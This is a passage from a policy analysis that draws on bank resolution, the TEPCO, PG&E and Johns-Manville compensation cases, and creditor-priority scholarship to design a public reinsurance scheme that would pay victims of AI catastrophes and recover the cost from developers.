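In October 2026, the Supreme Court also ruled that the government had lawfully canceled or cut bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). The Federal Administrative Court had said that the government could suspend the bonuses during the rescue but not cancel them permanently. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court found the lower court had read the law too narrowly and overlooked the legislature's intent.

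That ruling may help FINMA, since the same lower court decided the bond case. But the bond case also depends on what the contracts said and whether the required event had happened, neither of which the bonus case settled. The bond case was still pending in late October. If the bondholders win, UBS might have to reinstate the bonds, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss investors push for UBS to settle over Credit Suisse bond write-off*. UBS would then owe CHF 16.5 billion that it had not expected to owe when it agreed to the price.

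This dispute is also a warning for any scheme that would penalize the owners of a solvent AI developer. An authority that uses a power written the same week to take investors' property, while the company still meets its financial requirements, should expect years of litigation.

### Why officials avoid the tools they prepared

Zhang gives two explanations for what happened in 2023. The first is that resolution deals with one firm at a time, which does little good when people doubt the whole system. If depositors at a hundred banks are afraid, resolving one bank in an orderly way does not show customers of the other ninety-nine that their money is safe.

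Zhang supports this with examples of crises that ended after the government acted on the whole system. In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed all the banks and had regulators examine them before they reopened, and Congress created deposit insurance that year. In 2008, the Federal Reserve lent to entire markets after narrower measures had failed. In 2023, its new lending program was open to any eligible bank. These cases support his explanation, but in each of them the government did several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from them which measure restored confidence.

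Zhang thinks resolution could still work when only one firm is in trouble. One of his examples is Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that lost about 30% of its funding in ten days in 1984. But the FDIC stopped that crisis by promising to protect all the bank's depositors and creditors, however much they were owed. The case shows that supporting one bank can stop a panic, but not that officials can do so while imposing losses on creditors.

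His second explanation is that officials will not try an untested tool during a panic. At Silicon Valley Bank, they could not easily tell whether the trouble was confined to one firm. The bank had unusually many uninsured deposits, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds at every bank. Wealthy investors, including David Sacks and Bill Ackman, were publicly demanding a rescue. Officials would face criticism for an unnecessary rescue, but a failed attempt at resolution might cause a recession.

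Credit Suisse fits this second explanation better than the first. Zhang considers its trouble specific to the bank, which had suffered years of scandals and poor results, and the authorities chose a merger even though they had a finished plan. But his account is not entirely consistent, because he also says that fears spreading from Silicon Valley Bank triggered the run on Credit Suisse. Swiss officials may have had good reason to worry about other banks.

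### Practicing on smaller firms

Zhang wants regulators to practice on firms that are large enough to matter but too small to bring down the financial system. He suggests that Congress lower the general size threshold for the Dodd-Frank resolution rules from $250 billion in assets to between $10 billion and $50 billion. A threshold of $25 billion would cover at least 85 bank holding companies, compared with 34 at $100 billion. Practicing on smaller banks would prove little, since the FDIC already closes them routinely and nobody expects a bailout.

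Experience seems to help authorities act faster. The Federal Reserve took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs during the financial crisis. When the pandemic began, it set up thirteen in two months, partly by reusing the earlier designs. But lending during a panic is more popular than imposing losses, so experience with resolution may not make officials more willing to use it.

The proposal also has a legal problem. The $250 billion threshold determines which firms must file living wills. Title II has no minimum size, but it requires that a firm's bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and a firm small enough to practice on safely may not meet that condition. Congress would therefore have to relax the condition as well as lower the threshold, and Zhang thinks Congress is unlikely to adopt his proposal.

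The FDIC would also rarely get to practice. No American bank with more than about $6 billion in assets failed between May 2023 and the end of November 2026, so even a $10 billion threshold would have given it no chance to do so.

### The case that the framework works

Defenders of the framework can point out that 2023 did not test the American version of bail-in, because none of the eight US groups that must keep long-term debt to absorb losses failed that year. Elsewhere, Banco Popular's investors lost their money in 2017, and in March 2023 the Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1.

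Planning may also be useful even if officials never carry out the plan. Some scholars argue that writing a living will makes a bank's managers notice how complicated their company has become, and Zhang cites research on one large bank that simplified its operations as a result. He doubts that the benefit lasts, because revising a plan for the tenth time takes much less work than writing the first, and because after 2023 a bank may not take regulators seriously when they call its plan unrealistic.

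Bond prices offer a more direct test, because investors who expect a bailout will lend to a risky bank cheaply. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing each year and its bondholders would lose 60% of their money without a bailout. This table shows the extra interest they would need just to cover their expected losses:

| Chance that the bank fails in a year | Chance of a bailout if it fails | Extra interest needed |
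|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.45% |
| 3% | 75% | 0.45% |

A rise from 0.15% to 0.45% could mean that investors no longer expect a bailout, or that they think the bank has become three times as likely to fail. Researchers therefore have to estimate the risk of failure separately.

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu compared what the most important US banks paid to borrow before and after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. After adjusting for how close each bank was to insolvency, they found that borrowing costs had risen substantially and that market prices implied a significantly lower probability of a bailout. This is good evidence that bondholders came to expect larger losses. It cannot show which reform changed their expectations, or whether they still expected such losses after the rescues of 2023.

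It also conflicts with Zhang's claim that nobody believes regulators will resolve the largest firms in an orderly way. The disagreement may be partly about different creditors. Bondholders have seen authorities impose losses on other bondholders, while large depositors have seen the government protect other large depositors. Zhang cites an article by the legal scholar Michael Ohlrogge on why uninsured depositors have "become de facto insured." So a government can convince one group of creditors that it will let them lose money without convincing another.

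### How to recognize a credible threat

The best evidence that an authority will impose losses is that it has already done so at a firm of similar size. An AI reinsurance scheme would start without that evidence, and could go years without it if disasters were rare. Its managers could gain some experience before a catastrophe by enforcing the rules after smaller breaches.

Who would lose money also matters. Officials can impose losses on long-term bondholders more easily than on Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors, who included companies that needed their accounts to pay wages. Officials will probably abandon a plan that depends on imposing losses on people the public will want to protect.

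A credible authority can also get cash immediately, without a new political decision. In March 2023, the fight over the debt limit may have made Title II's credit line politically hard to use. The legal powers should also be in place in advance, because a law that already states when and in what order investors lose their claims is harder to challenge than an emergency clause written over a few days.

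Market prices can show whether investors believe the threat. When a company takes more risk, its lenders should demand more interest and its insurers higher premiums. If bad news about the company barely raises its borrowing costs, its lenders may be counting on a rescue.

Finally, a threat is more credible if officials have no easy way to spare the people it targets. In 2023, American officials protected uninsured depositors, which required the same approvals as using Title II. They had no similar way to protect shareholders once a bank was in receivership, and the shareholders lost everything. An AI scheme would mainly need to threaten a developer's owners with losses while paying the people the developer had harmed. For that purpose, the American record is more encouraging than the failure to use Title II suggests, because officials have repeatedly wiped out a bank's owners while protecting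 its customers.

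## How injured people were paid when a company could not cover the harm it caused

Unlike bank depositors, people injured by a company have to prove their claims, and some fall ill only decades later. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) faced more such claims than it could pay after the Fukushima nuclear accident, as did the California utility PG&E after a series of wildfires and the asbestos producer Johns-Manville. All three stayed in business, but their victims fared very differently, largely because the money came from different sources.

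### TEPCO and the Japanese state

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan, and three reactors at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down. About 470,000 people had to leave their homes, and more than 20,000 still cannot return (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, Xinhua News Agency, 2026).

Japanese law made TEPCO alone liable for the damage. Nagato (2019), in *Tax Losses and Excessive Risk Taking Under Limited Liability*, explains that a nuclear operator must pay for all the damage from an accident, even if it was not at fault. It must also have insurance or other security, but only for ¥120 billion per site (about $880 million at mid-2022 exchange rates). The law excuses an operator after an exceptional natural disaster. TEPCO argued that this exception might apply, but the government disagreed and the company eventually accepted liability.

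At the end of March 2011, TEPCO had ¥14.8 trillion of assets and ¥13.2 trillion of debts, which left ¥1.6 trillion of equity. The government's early estimate of the compensation alone was ¥4.5 trillion. By 2017 TEPCO had paid about ¥7.7 trillion.

Banks provided the first emergency money. CNIC's *Why wasn't TEPCO bankrupted?*, a commentary from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, cites news reports that eight institutions lent TEPCO almost ¥1.9 trillion in March 2011, at the same interest rate as before the accident. A senior official had urged them to help. The loans let TEPCO buy fuel and repay maturing bonds, but were far too small to cover compensation as well.

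In August 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament created a state-backed compensation facility. The facility raises money through government bonds and guaranteed loans and gives it to TEPCO, which pays the victims. The money TEPCO receives is legally a grant, so it does not add to TEPCO's debts or make it insolvent. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators then pay the facility annual contributions, much like loan repayments. The other operators had nothing to do with the accident but may bear almost as much of the cost as TEPCO. Nagato cites official estimates that TEPCO will eventually contribute between ¥3.4 trillion and ¥6.1 trillion, and the other operators between ¥3.1 trillion and ¥5.3 trillion.

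The facility also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares in July 2012, giving it 50.1% of the votes, which it can raise to 75% by converting some of the shares. Existing shareholders kept their shares, but each now represented a smaller part of the company. Claims Journal (2011) reported that the government's original plan was also designed to protect bondholders, and that the government expected TEPCO to stop paying dividends for several years.

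CNIC argues that TEPCO's investors suffered no losses and that the public bore the cost instead. This is roughly true of the bondholders and banks, but the shareholders lost dividends and control. They still kept a stake in a company whose debts to victims were several times its equity. Nagato points out that they also gained a tax advantage, because TEPCO can deduct its contributions from taxable profits for as long as it pays them. A company that had borrowed to pay compensation would have had only nine or ten years to deduct its losses.

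The state has yet to recover its money, and it plans to recoup about ¥4 trillion of decontamination costs by selling its TEPCO shares, so the timing depends partly on the share price. Japan's Board of Audit estimated in November 2026 that the state would recover its money in fiscal year 2050 at the earliest, and 15 years later if the share price did not rise (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026). TEPCO may let outside companies take a majority stake in its non-nuclear business (*TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz*, 2026).

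Disputes over what victims deserved continued despite the public money. In September 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay a total of about ¥90 million to some of the 221 evacuees who had asked for ¥2.9 billion. It found that the state was not liable. The evacuees plan to appeal. More than 12,000 people have joined similar lawsuits across Japan.

### Why Japan avoided a court-led insolvency

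Nagato lists four reasons why the government did not put TEPCO through insolvency proceedings:

- Investors were unlikely to finance a reorganized TEPCO while nobody knew how much the compensation and the dismantling of the reactors would cost.
- Victims would have had to file claims with the court, which was unrealistic for so many displaced people.
- Compensation would have had to wait for a reorganization plan.
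- TEPCO's bondholders would have ranked ahead of the victims.

CNIC adds that insolvency might have disrupted work at the damaged plant. Insolvency was also a financial worry because TEPCO had more corporate bonds outstanding than any other company in Japan, according to GEPR's *What to Do about Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO)* (2012).

The electricity law gave bondholders first claim on a utility's assets, and TEPCO owed them ¥4.4 trillion. Victims would have shared whatever remained with banks, suppliers and other creditors. The table gives rough estimates of how much victims would have recovered if all debts other than the bonds had ranked equally with compensation. The estimates leave out the cost of dismantling the reactors.

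| Compensation owed | Value of TEPCO's assets | Victims' recovery with bonds first | Victims' recovery with bonds ranking equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥4.5 trillion | ¥14.8 trillion (book value) | 78% | 84% |
| ¥7.9 trillion | ¥14.8 trillion (book value) | 62% | 70% |
| ¥7.9 trillion | ¥10.4 trillion (30% less) | 36% | 49% |

The bondholders' priority would have hurt victims most if TEPCO's assets had sold for much less than their book value. But even if the bonds had ranked equally with victims' claims, TEPCO could not have paid victims in full, so they needed money from outside the company.

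Several Japanese scholars proposed instead that TEPCO enter bankruptcy, with its shareholders losing everything and its lenders bearing losses, while the government paid victims directly. This resembles how the FDIC treats insured depositors. Victims would not have had to wait for a court, and if the government had taken over their claims, it would have ranked behind the bondholders for repayment in their place.

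The proposal did not settle who would run the damaged plant. A bridge company might have kept the engineers at work under new owners, but it would still have needed public money for decades, since no private buyer would have accepted an unlimited clean-up bill. That explains why the state had to support the business, but not why the old shareholders had to keep part of it.

### The ¥13 trillion judgment

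In July 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13.32 trillion ($97 billion) for failing to prepare the plant for a tsunami. Fortune (2022) reported that 48 shareholders had brought the case. They sued on the company's behalf, so the money would have gone to TEPCO and not directly to victims. According to CNIC's *News Watch*, about ¥7.8 trillion of the total was for compensation TEPCO had to pay.

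The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on June 6, 2025. The case centered on a 2002 government earthquake assessment, which had indicated a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 meters. The High Court found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami that struck the plant, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Arab News Japan (2025) reported that one plaintiff said she would take the case to the Supreme Court. Three months before the High Court's ruling, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of two of the executives on criminal negligence charges; a third defendant had died.

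No executive could have paid more than a tiny fraction of ¥13 trillion, so the order's size added little to the threat of personal ruin. Proving fault was the harder problem, because the courts had to decide how seriously the executives should have taken a disputed forecast. But in the Silicon Valley Bank case, the judge could point to written risk limits that the bank's officers knew they were exceeding.

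### PG&E and the price of its shares

PG&E's power equipment started fires in northern California in 2015, 2017 and 2018. The last, the Camp Fire, killed 85 people and destroyed much of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and agreed that December to a $13.5 billion settlement with the victims, to be paid half in cash and half in its own shares.

The PG&E Fire Victim Trust opened in July 2020 to assess the claims and distribute the money. It received 22.19% of the reorganized company's shares, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Electrical corporations* (2026). PG&E's lenders did better than the victims. ElevenFlo, a trade blog about corporate restructuring, reports that the company repaid or reinstated about $24 billion of debt in full. The old shareholders kept their shares, but the new shares issued under the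 plan diluted their stake.

The trust held about 478 million shares, which had to sell for an average of $14.13 to raise the promised $6.75 billion. In 2021 the share price was around $10. The table shows how much the price mattered. It uses the $19.57 billion the trust eventually awarded and ignores the trust's expenses and other income.

| Price per share | Value of the shares | Shares plus $6.75 billion in cash | Proportion of awards covered |
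|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $4.8 billion | $11.5 billion | 59% |
| $14.13 | $6.75 billion | $13.5 billion | 69% |
| $17.70 | $8.5 billion | $15.2 billion | 78% |

The trustees had to choose between selling shares at a low price and making victims wait, and they mostly chose to wait. They first sold shares in January 2022 and sold the last 67.7 million in December 2023 for $1.2 billion, or about $17.70 each. In all, the trust raised more than $14 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments*.

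People who had lost their homes received their money from the Fire Victim Trust in installments. The trust made its first preliminary payments in November 2020, two years after the Camp Fire. By the end of June 2021 it had paid out $436 million, or 3.2% of the settlement, according to the consumer group United Policyholders. In February 2022 the trust raised payments from 30% to 45% of each approved claim, and further increases brought them to 70% by October 2024. The final payment in October 2026 raised the total to 71.25%. By then the trust had paid $13.96 billion to about 66,000 people, $5.6 billion less than it had awarded them.

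The California Senate committee says that tying compensation to the share price "proved problematic for victims." It delayed payment and left victims unsure how much the shares would bring in, but it did not cause the final shortfall. The $13.5 billion would have covered only about 69% of the awards even if PG&E had paid it all in cash on the first day, and the shares eventually brought in slightly more than planned.

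The shortfall arose because the settlement fixed the total before the trust had assessed the claims. PG&E did not have to add anything when the awards came to $19.57 billion, so the victims bore the risk that the settlement was too small. The old shareholders, who would normally rank behind the victims, still kept part of the company.

PG&E's chief executive resigned soon after the Camp Fire, and almost all of its top managers and directors eventually left under pressure from the governor, the Sacramento Bee reported. Former directors and officers settled a lawsuit by the trust for $117 million, which came from a $200 million insurance policy, according to NBC Bay Area's *$117 Million Settlement Over PG&E Corporate Mismanagement in 2017, 2018 Wildfires*. The settlement equaled 0.6% of what the trust awarded to victims, and the money went to federal agencies that had claims over the fires.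 This helped victims indirectly, because the trust had to settle most of those claims before it could use later recoveries for other victims.

In 2019, California created the Wildfire Fund to help pay for fires caused by utilities. It covers claims above $1 billion a year, or above the utility's required insurance if that is higher. Utilities' shareholders and customers are to contribute about $21 billion in total. The fund resembles public reinsurance, but it does not cover the earlier fires that bankrupted PG&E.

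Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on September 30, 2026 that requires state regulators to look for ways to make up the shortfall from those earlier fires (Vasek, 2026, *Newsom signs law to help Camp Fire survivors seek full settlement awards*). The regulators must report by January 2028. They must consider using dividends, retained earnings or new equity, and they may not recommend charging customers (California Farm Bureau, 2026, *AB 2700 Advances to Senate Floor*). Shareholders might therefore pay for the shortfall after all. But many of them could have bought their shares after the fires, and investors who sold in the meantime would pay nothing.

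### Johns-Manville and the victims who had not yet fallen ill

Asbestos can cause fatal disease decades after someone breathes it in. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It became the first company to use Chapter 11 to set up a fund for mass injury claims, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Victims waited six years for the fund, known as the Manville trust, which opened in 1988 and was funded partly with a large block of the company's shares.

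The trust ran into financial trouble almost immediately. It switched to paying every claimant the same percentage of their claim's value, so that early claimants would not use up the money. Lederer (2005) testified to the US Senate that the trust set this percentage at 10% and cut it to 5% in June 2001 after claims increased. A person with a $100,000 claim would have received $10,000 before the cut and $5,000 after it.

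The trust was originally funded with about $2.2 billion and had received more than 690,000 claims by September 2005, or roughly $3,200 per claim before investment gains and expenses. The amounts varied widely because the claims ranged from minor conditions to fatal cancers.

It is hard for a trust like this to choose the right percentage because it has to estimate future claims. Suppose a trust has $1 billion, faces $1 billion of claims today, and expects another $1 billion later. It pays today's victims 50% and keeps $500 million in reserve. If later claims reach $3 billion instead, the reserve will cover only 17% of them. If the trust had known that claims would total $4 billion, it would have paid everyone 25%.

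Reserving more money protects later victims but leaves less for current ones, some of whom may die before the trustees know they can afford to pay more. A trust can later raise the percentage of each claim it pays, as PG&E's did, but it cannot easily take money back from people it has already paid.

Many other asbestos companies have used the same approach. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, counted 60 asbestos trusts set up between 1988 and 2011, with about $37 billion in total assets. The Bankruptcy Code requires these trusts to compensate both present and future victims. The law can require a trust to treat both groups fairly, but it cannot ensure that the company has put in enough money for either.

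### Speed, certainty and the owners' stake

Outside money made the biggest difference to how quickly victims could be paid. Japan's facility had its first funding plan for TEPCO eight months after the accident. The PG&E and Manville trusts had to wait for a bankruptcy court to approve a plan and for the company to hand over cash and shares. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of public money, because Japanese law also did not require victims to prove that TEPCO was at fault.

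Outside money also determines who bears the risk of a falling share price. The Japanese government can hold its TEPCO shares until 2050 or even 2065. A family in temporary housing cannot wait that long, and it may not want its compensation to depend on the success of the company that burned down its home. Paying victims in shares can also set their financial interests against public safety. If a regulator had imposed an expensive safety program on PG&E while the trust still held its stake, the share price might have fallen, reducing the victims' compensation.

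But shares should not be ruled out, because they may be the most valuable thing a damaged company can offer. At $14.13 a share, PG&E's equity was worth about $30 billion, so another 20% of the company would have covered the $6.1 billion by which the awards exceeded the settlement. Some of the equity belonged to investors who had put in new money, and they might have refused to invest on worse terms. Even so, the reorganized company had enough value to give victims more without shutting down. A government could have paid victims in cash, taken the shares itself, and waited for the price to recover.

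There were good reasons to keep all three companies running. TEPCO had to control a damaged nuclear plant, PG&E supplied electricity to millions of people, and Johns-Manville's future profits could help pay asbestos victims. None of these reasons required the old shareholders to keep a stake, and bank resolution keeps a business running without leaving them as its owners. Japan and California left the shareholders in place, which was easier to defend because the companies looked solvent on paper. TEPCO looked solvent because it received grants that offset its compensation costs, and PG&E because its settlement capped what it owed.

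A trust with a fixed sum has to hold money back, and so delay payments, until it knows how many people will claim. The Manville trust still could not hold back enough. PG&E's victims were easier to count because they had a filing deadline in February 2021, yet they waited until 2026 for their last payment. A government or an industry-wide fund can avoid this delay by paying each victim in full as soon as it approves the claim and raising more money if further victims appear. Taxpayers or other companies then bear the risk that the total will be larger than expected.

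## Paying AI victims first and recovering the money afterwards

A public reinsurance scheme for AI could copy deposit insurance by paying victims' valid claims beyond what the developer's private insurance covers, whether or not the developer had met the scheme's safety conditions. If the developer had met them, it would owe nothing more, because its premiums had paid for that cover. If it had broken them, it would lose its cover, as it might under an ordinary policy, and the reinsurer would take over the victims' claims and seek repayment from it.

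Many European countries already protect workers this way. When an employer becomes insolvent, a wage guarantee fund promptly pays the workers' unpaid wages up to a legal limit, then claims against the employer in their place. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, consider these funds the most effective protection for workers because they pay regardless of the employer's financial condition.

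American nuclear law has a narrower version. After a serious reactor accident, nuclear operators must pay charges called deferred premiums toward the compensation. If an operator doesn't pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays in its place, and the operator must reimburse the NRC under an agreement signed in advance (NRC, *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*, 1977). The payment also gives the NRC a lien, a legal claim on property, over everything the operator owns (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). An operator that can afford to repay but hasn't done so within 120 days faces a 30-day suspension of its license (eCFR). These rules cover unpaid premiums, not broken safety conditions, but an AI scheme could borrow the signed agreement, the lien and the threat of suspension.

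### A $20 billion accident

Suppose an AI system causes $20 billion of harm and the developer is liable for all of it. Private insurance pays $1 billion. The developer's assets are then worth $18 billion. It owes $10 billion to lenders who hold collateral, $5 billion to other lenders and suppliers, and the remaining $19 billion to its victims.

Without a scheme, the secured lenders take their $10 billion first. That leaves $8 billion for $24 billion of unsecured claims, so each unsecured creditor gets a third of what the developer owes them. The victims collect $6.3 billion from the developer and $7.3 billion in all, or 37 cents on the dollar.

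With a scheme, the victims get the full $20 billion. The reinsurer pays $19 billion, collects the same $6.3 billion from the developer and loses $12.7 billion. The scheme moves the victims' loss to the reinsurer without reducing it.

Private insurers, like the reinsurer, need to pay victims despite a breach. If the private insurer in the example refused to pay because of the breach, the reinsurer would have to pay $20 billion and would lose $13.6 billion. The law could require private insurers to pay, and rank the reinsurer's claim against the developer ahead of any claim they then have.

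### Who counts as a protected victim

A useful test is whether the claimant could have protected itself beforehand. Bebchuk and Fried (1997), in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*, call a creditor "nonadjusting" if it cannot or does not change its terms to reflect what the borrower has promised to others. A bank can raise its interest rate when it sees a company pledging its assets to other lenders, but a stranger whom the company injures never negotiated terms with it.

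By this test, the scheme should cover bystanders who are hurt or lose their homes, as well as ordinary customers. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription could in theory study the developer's debts before signing up, but the effort would far outweigh any savings, as Bebchuk and Fried point out about small creditors generally. The scheme should exclude the developer's shareholders, lenders and senior executives, and large companies that negotiated their own contracts with it. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would similarly keep senior executives out of wage guarantee funds.

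Businesses that never dealt with the developer are harder to fit into such a scheme. If an AI-enabled attack shuts down a payment network, a restaurant 500 miles away may lose a weekend's trade, and so may its suppliers. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses like these, partly because there is no obvious point at which liability would end. A scheme could cover physical damage and the direct victims of the attack, and leave businesses affected indirectly to rely on their own insurance for lost trade.

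The law must also decide whether the scheme covers victims abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives patients false health information, the local company may well be liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Excluding foreign patients would make the scheme cheaper, but they would then be left to sue the developer while the reinsurer was trying to collect the developer's remaining assets.

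### Payment caps

US deposit insurance stops at $250,000, and customers with more can spread their money across several banks. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez similarly defend caps on wage guarantees by arguing that better-paid workers can usually judge an employer's finances, put savings elsewhere and find another job.

Neither argument applies to a person with a brain injury, whose lifetime care may cost several million dollars. A uniform cap would reduce compensation most for the people with the worst injuries. The scheme could instead pay medical costs and lost earnings in full, set standard amounts for pain and suffering, and cap business losses. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez note that injured people receive far larger awards in the United States than elsewhere, so standard amounts would matter a good deal there.

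A cap also means that the victim and the reinsurer can both have claims for the same loss. Suppose a factory loses $40 million and the scheme pays it $5 million. The factory still has a claim for $35 million, and the reinsurer has one for $5 million. If unsecured creditors receive a third of what they are owed, the factory gets another $11.7 million. The law could instead let the factory collect first, so that it also receives the reinsurer's share, which would raise the $11.7 million to $13.3 million. In bank resolution, the insurance fund and uninsured depositors recover the same proportion of their claims, but a scheme meant to compensate victims has good reason to let them collect first.

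### Paying before anyone knows the total

Injured people need money for treatment and housing long before anyone can add up the damage. The reinsurer could pay a fixed sum within days on basic proof of identity and injury, then assess each claim and pay the final award minus that sum.

American nuclear law also allows early payments, but it assumes a limited fund. A court must approve any payments beyond 15% of the legal limit on liability, so that the first claimants do not use up money that later ones will need. A reinsurer that could borrow from the Treasury would not need this restriction. It would still need protection against fraud, so it should be able to reclaim money from someone who lied about an injury, but not from someone who healed faster than the doctors expected.

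Before paying anyone, the reinsurer has to know that the scheme covers the event. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a policy paper from a Washington research institute, recommends that the law specify the kind of AI failure covered, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The two sides settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack, which is too long for a sick person to wait for payment.

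AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. In one version, the money would go into escrow when a defined technical failure occurred. This would protect it from the developer's other creditors, but victims would be paid only after a court confirmed liability. The article estimates that the first bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million, at most 2.5% of the harm in the example. The bonds could therefore help a reinsurer share its losses with investors, but could not replace the reinsurer.

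### What each side should have to prove

Victims of an AI accident would have to show that the event harmed them and how badly. They should not have to show that the developer was negligent or had broken a safety condition, since the developer holds most of the evidence on both questions. The reinsurer can raise those questions later, in its own case against the developer.

Subrogation gives the reinsurer only the claim that the victim had. If the victim would have lost in court because they couldn't prove the developer was negligent, the reinsurer will lose too. A scheme that requires less proof to pay victims than a court requires to hold the developer liable could therefore lose billions, even if the developer could afford to repay it.

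The law could close this gap by making developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, as it does for nuclear operators. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) supports this, partly because it would give insurers less reason to spend money disputing blame. The paper cites workers' compensation as a precedent. American employers became liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 as technology and safety practices improved. The decline fits the paper's argument, though machinery might have become safer anyway.

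A signed agreement like the NRC's offers another solution. Before joining the scheme, each developer would promise to repay whatever the reinsurer properly paid to victims if the developer had broken a material condition. The reinsurer would then have to prove the breach, but not that each victim could have won a lawsuit. In return, the developer should have a say in the rules for assessing claims, since it may have to repay them, but it should not be able to delay individual payments.

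Proving a breach requires good records made before the accident. CSIS describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would require the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year and again every six months. The auditors would report failures and weaknesses in the developers' safety controls. Whether or not the draft becomes law, dated reports like these would help a reinsurer the way Silicon Valley Bank's written risk limits helped the FDIC.

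### Why the reinsurer's place in the queue matters

Most countries rank injured people as ordinary unsecured creditors, though Casey and Gurrea-Martinez name Spain as one that gives them priority. A reinsurer that takes over the victims' claims also takes over their low priority. Bebchuk and Fried found the same problem in proposals for compulsory insurance. They wrote that if the insurer can reclaim its money only as an unsecured creditor, the law merely replaces one nonadjusting creditor with another.

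The developer can also make that position worse before any accident happens. Suppose it gives collateral to the creditors who hold its $5 billion of unsecured debt in exchange for a lower interest rate. After the accident, secured creditors take $15 billion of the $18 billion, and the reinsurer recovers $3 billion instead of $6.3 billion. The developer has saved on interest by giving its lenders money that would otherwise have gone to the reinsurer. Bebchuk and Fried describe this as selling the share that nonadjusting creditors would have received in bankruptcy.

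A higher rank would protect the reinsurer. The table returns to the original debts and shows who would bear the losses (in billions of dollars, rounded):

| Rank of the reinsurer's claim | Reinsurer recovers | Reinsurer's net loss | Secured lenders' loss | Unsecured creditors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to unsecured creditors | 6.3 | 12.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Ahead of unsecured creditors only | 8.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
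| Bebchuk and Fried's adjustable priority | 10.1 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Ahead of everyone | 18.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Ranking the reinsurer ahead of only the unsecured creditors is a poor compromise. The extra $1.7 billion comes entirely from them, and they may include small suppliers with no more bargaining power than the victims. The secured lenders, who were probably in the best position to insist on safety, lose nothing. Other lenders could also avoid the rule by demanding collateral.

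A lien like the NRC's would probably put the reinsurer in this middle position, because a new lien normally ranks behind the liens lenders already hold. Creditors generally can't create new liens once bankruptcy begins, so the law would have to create this one when the accident happens, before the developer could file for bankruptcy.

Bebchuk and Fried prefer to lower secured lenders' priority without putting victims first. Under their adjustable-priority rule, a court would work out what nonadjusting creditors would get if nobody held collateral, and they would receive that amount at the secured lenders' expense. In the example, $18 billion would be spread over $34 billion of claims, so the reinsurer would receive 53% of its $19 billion claim. The other unsecured creditors would get what they get under current law, on the assumption that they could have adjusted their terms.

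They accept that ranking victims first would make companies bear more of the harm they cause, but object that it would help only one group. Small suppliers and tax authorities cannot easily adjust either, and companies could still pledge assets at their expense.

The developer's owners receive nothing in any row of the table, but a higher rank for victims would still affect them before any accident, through the interest that lenders charge. If the accident had a 1% chance of happening each year, secured lenders who stood to lose all $10 billion would want about $100 million a year in extra interest to cover the risk. A safety program that cut the chance to 0.5% would save the developer about $50 million a year in interest, provided the lenders could tell that it worked.

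### Whether lenders would still lend

Casey and Gurrea-Martinez warn that lenders might respond to a new priority by raising interest rates, demanding more collateral or leaving the market. The danger is greatest for young developers that need to borrow heavily to build data centers. Established companies with large profits from other businesses could pay for data centers more easily, so the rule might reduce competition.

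Bebchuk and Fried offer two replies. The first is that secured lenders in the United States often recover less in bankruptcy than they are legally entitled to, and they lend anyway. The second is that if giving victims more does raise the total cost of credit, the increase reflects harm that victims previously bore. Bebchuk and Fried argue that few people would want to make loans cheaper by leaving injured people uncompensated. Some projects that lost their funding would also have done more harm than good.

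The second reply is stronger than the first. Lenders who tolerate modest losses of priority might not tolerate ranking behind a claim with no upper limit. In the example, a secured lender goes from losing nothing to losing everything, a much bigger change than the partial rules Bebchuk and Fried defended would cause.

Another objection is that once the reinsurer has paid the victims, a higher rank protects the state. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez point to France, where wages rank ahead of secured loans but a guarantee fund pays most of those wages, so the priority largely benefits the fund. They are skeptical of priority for public creditors, who can spread their losses and have unusual powers to gather information and enforce debts. They consider priority for injured people a second-best solution for places where insurance is inadequate.

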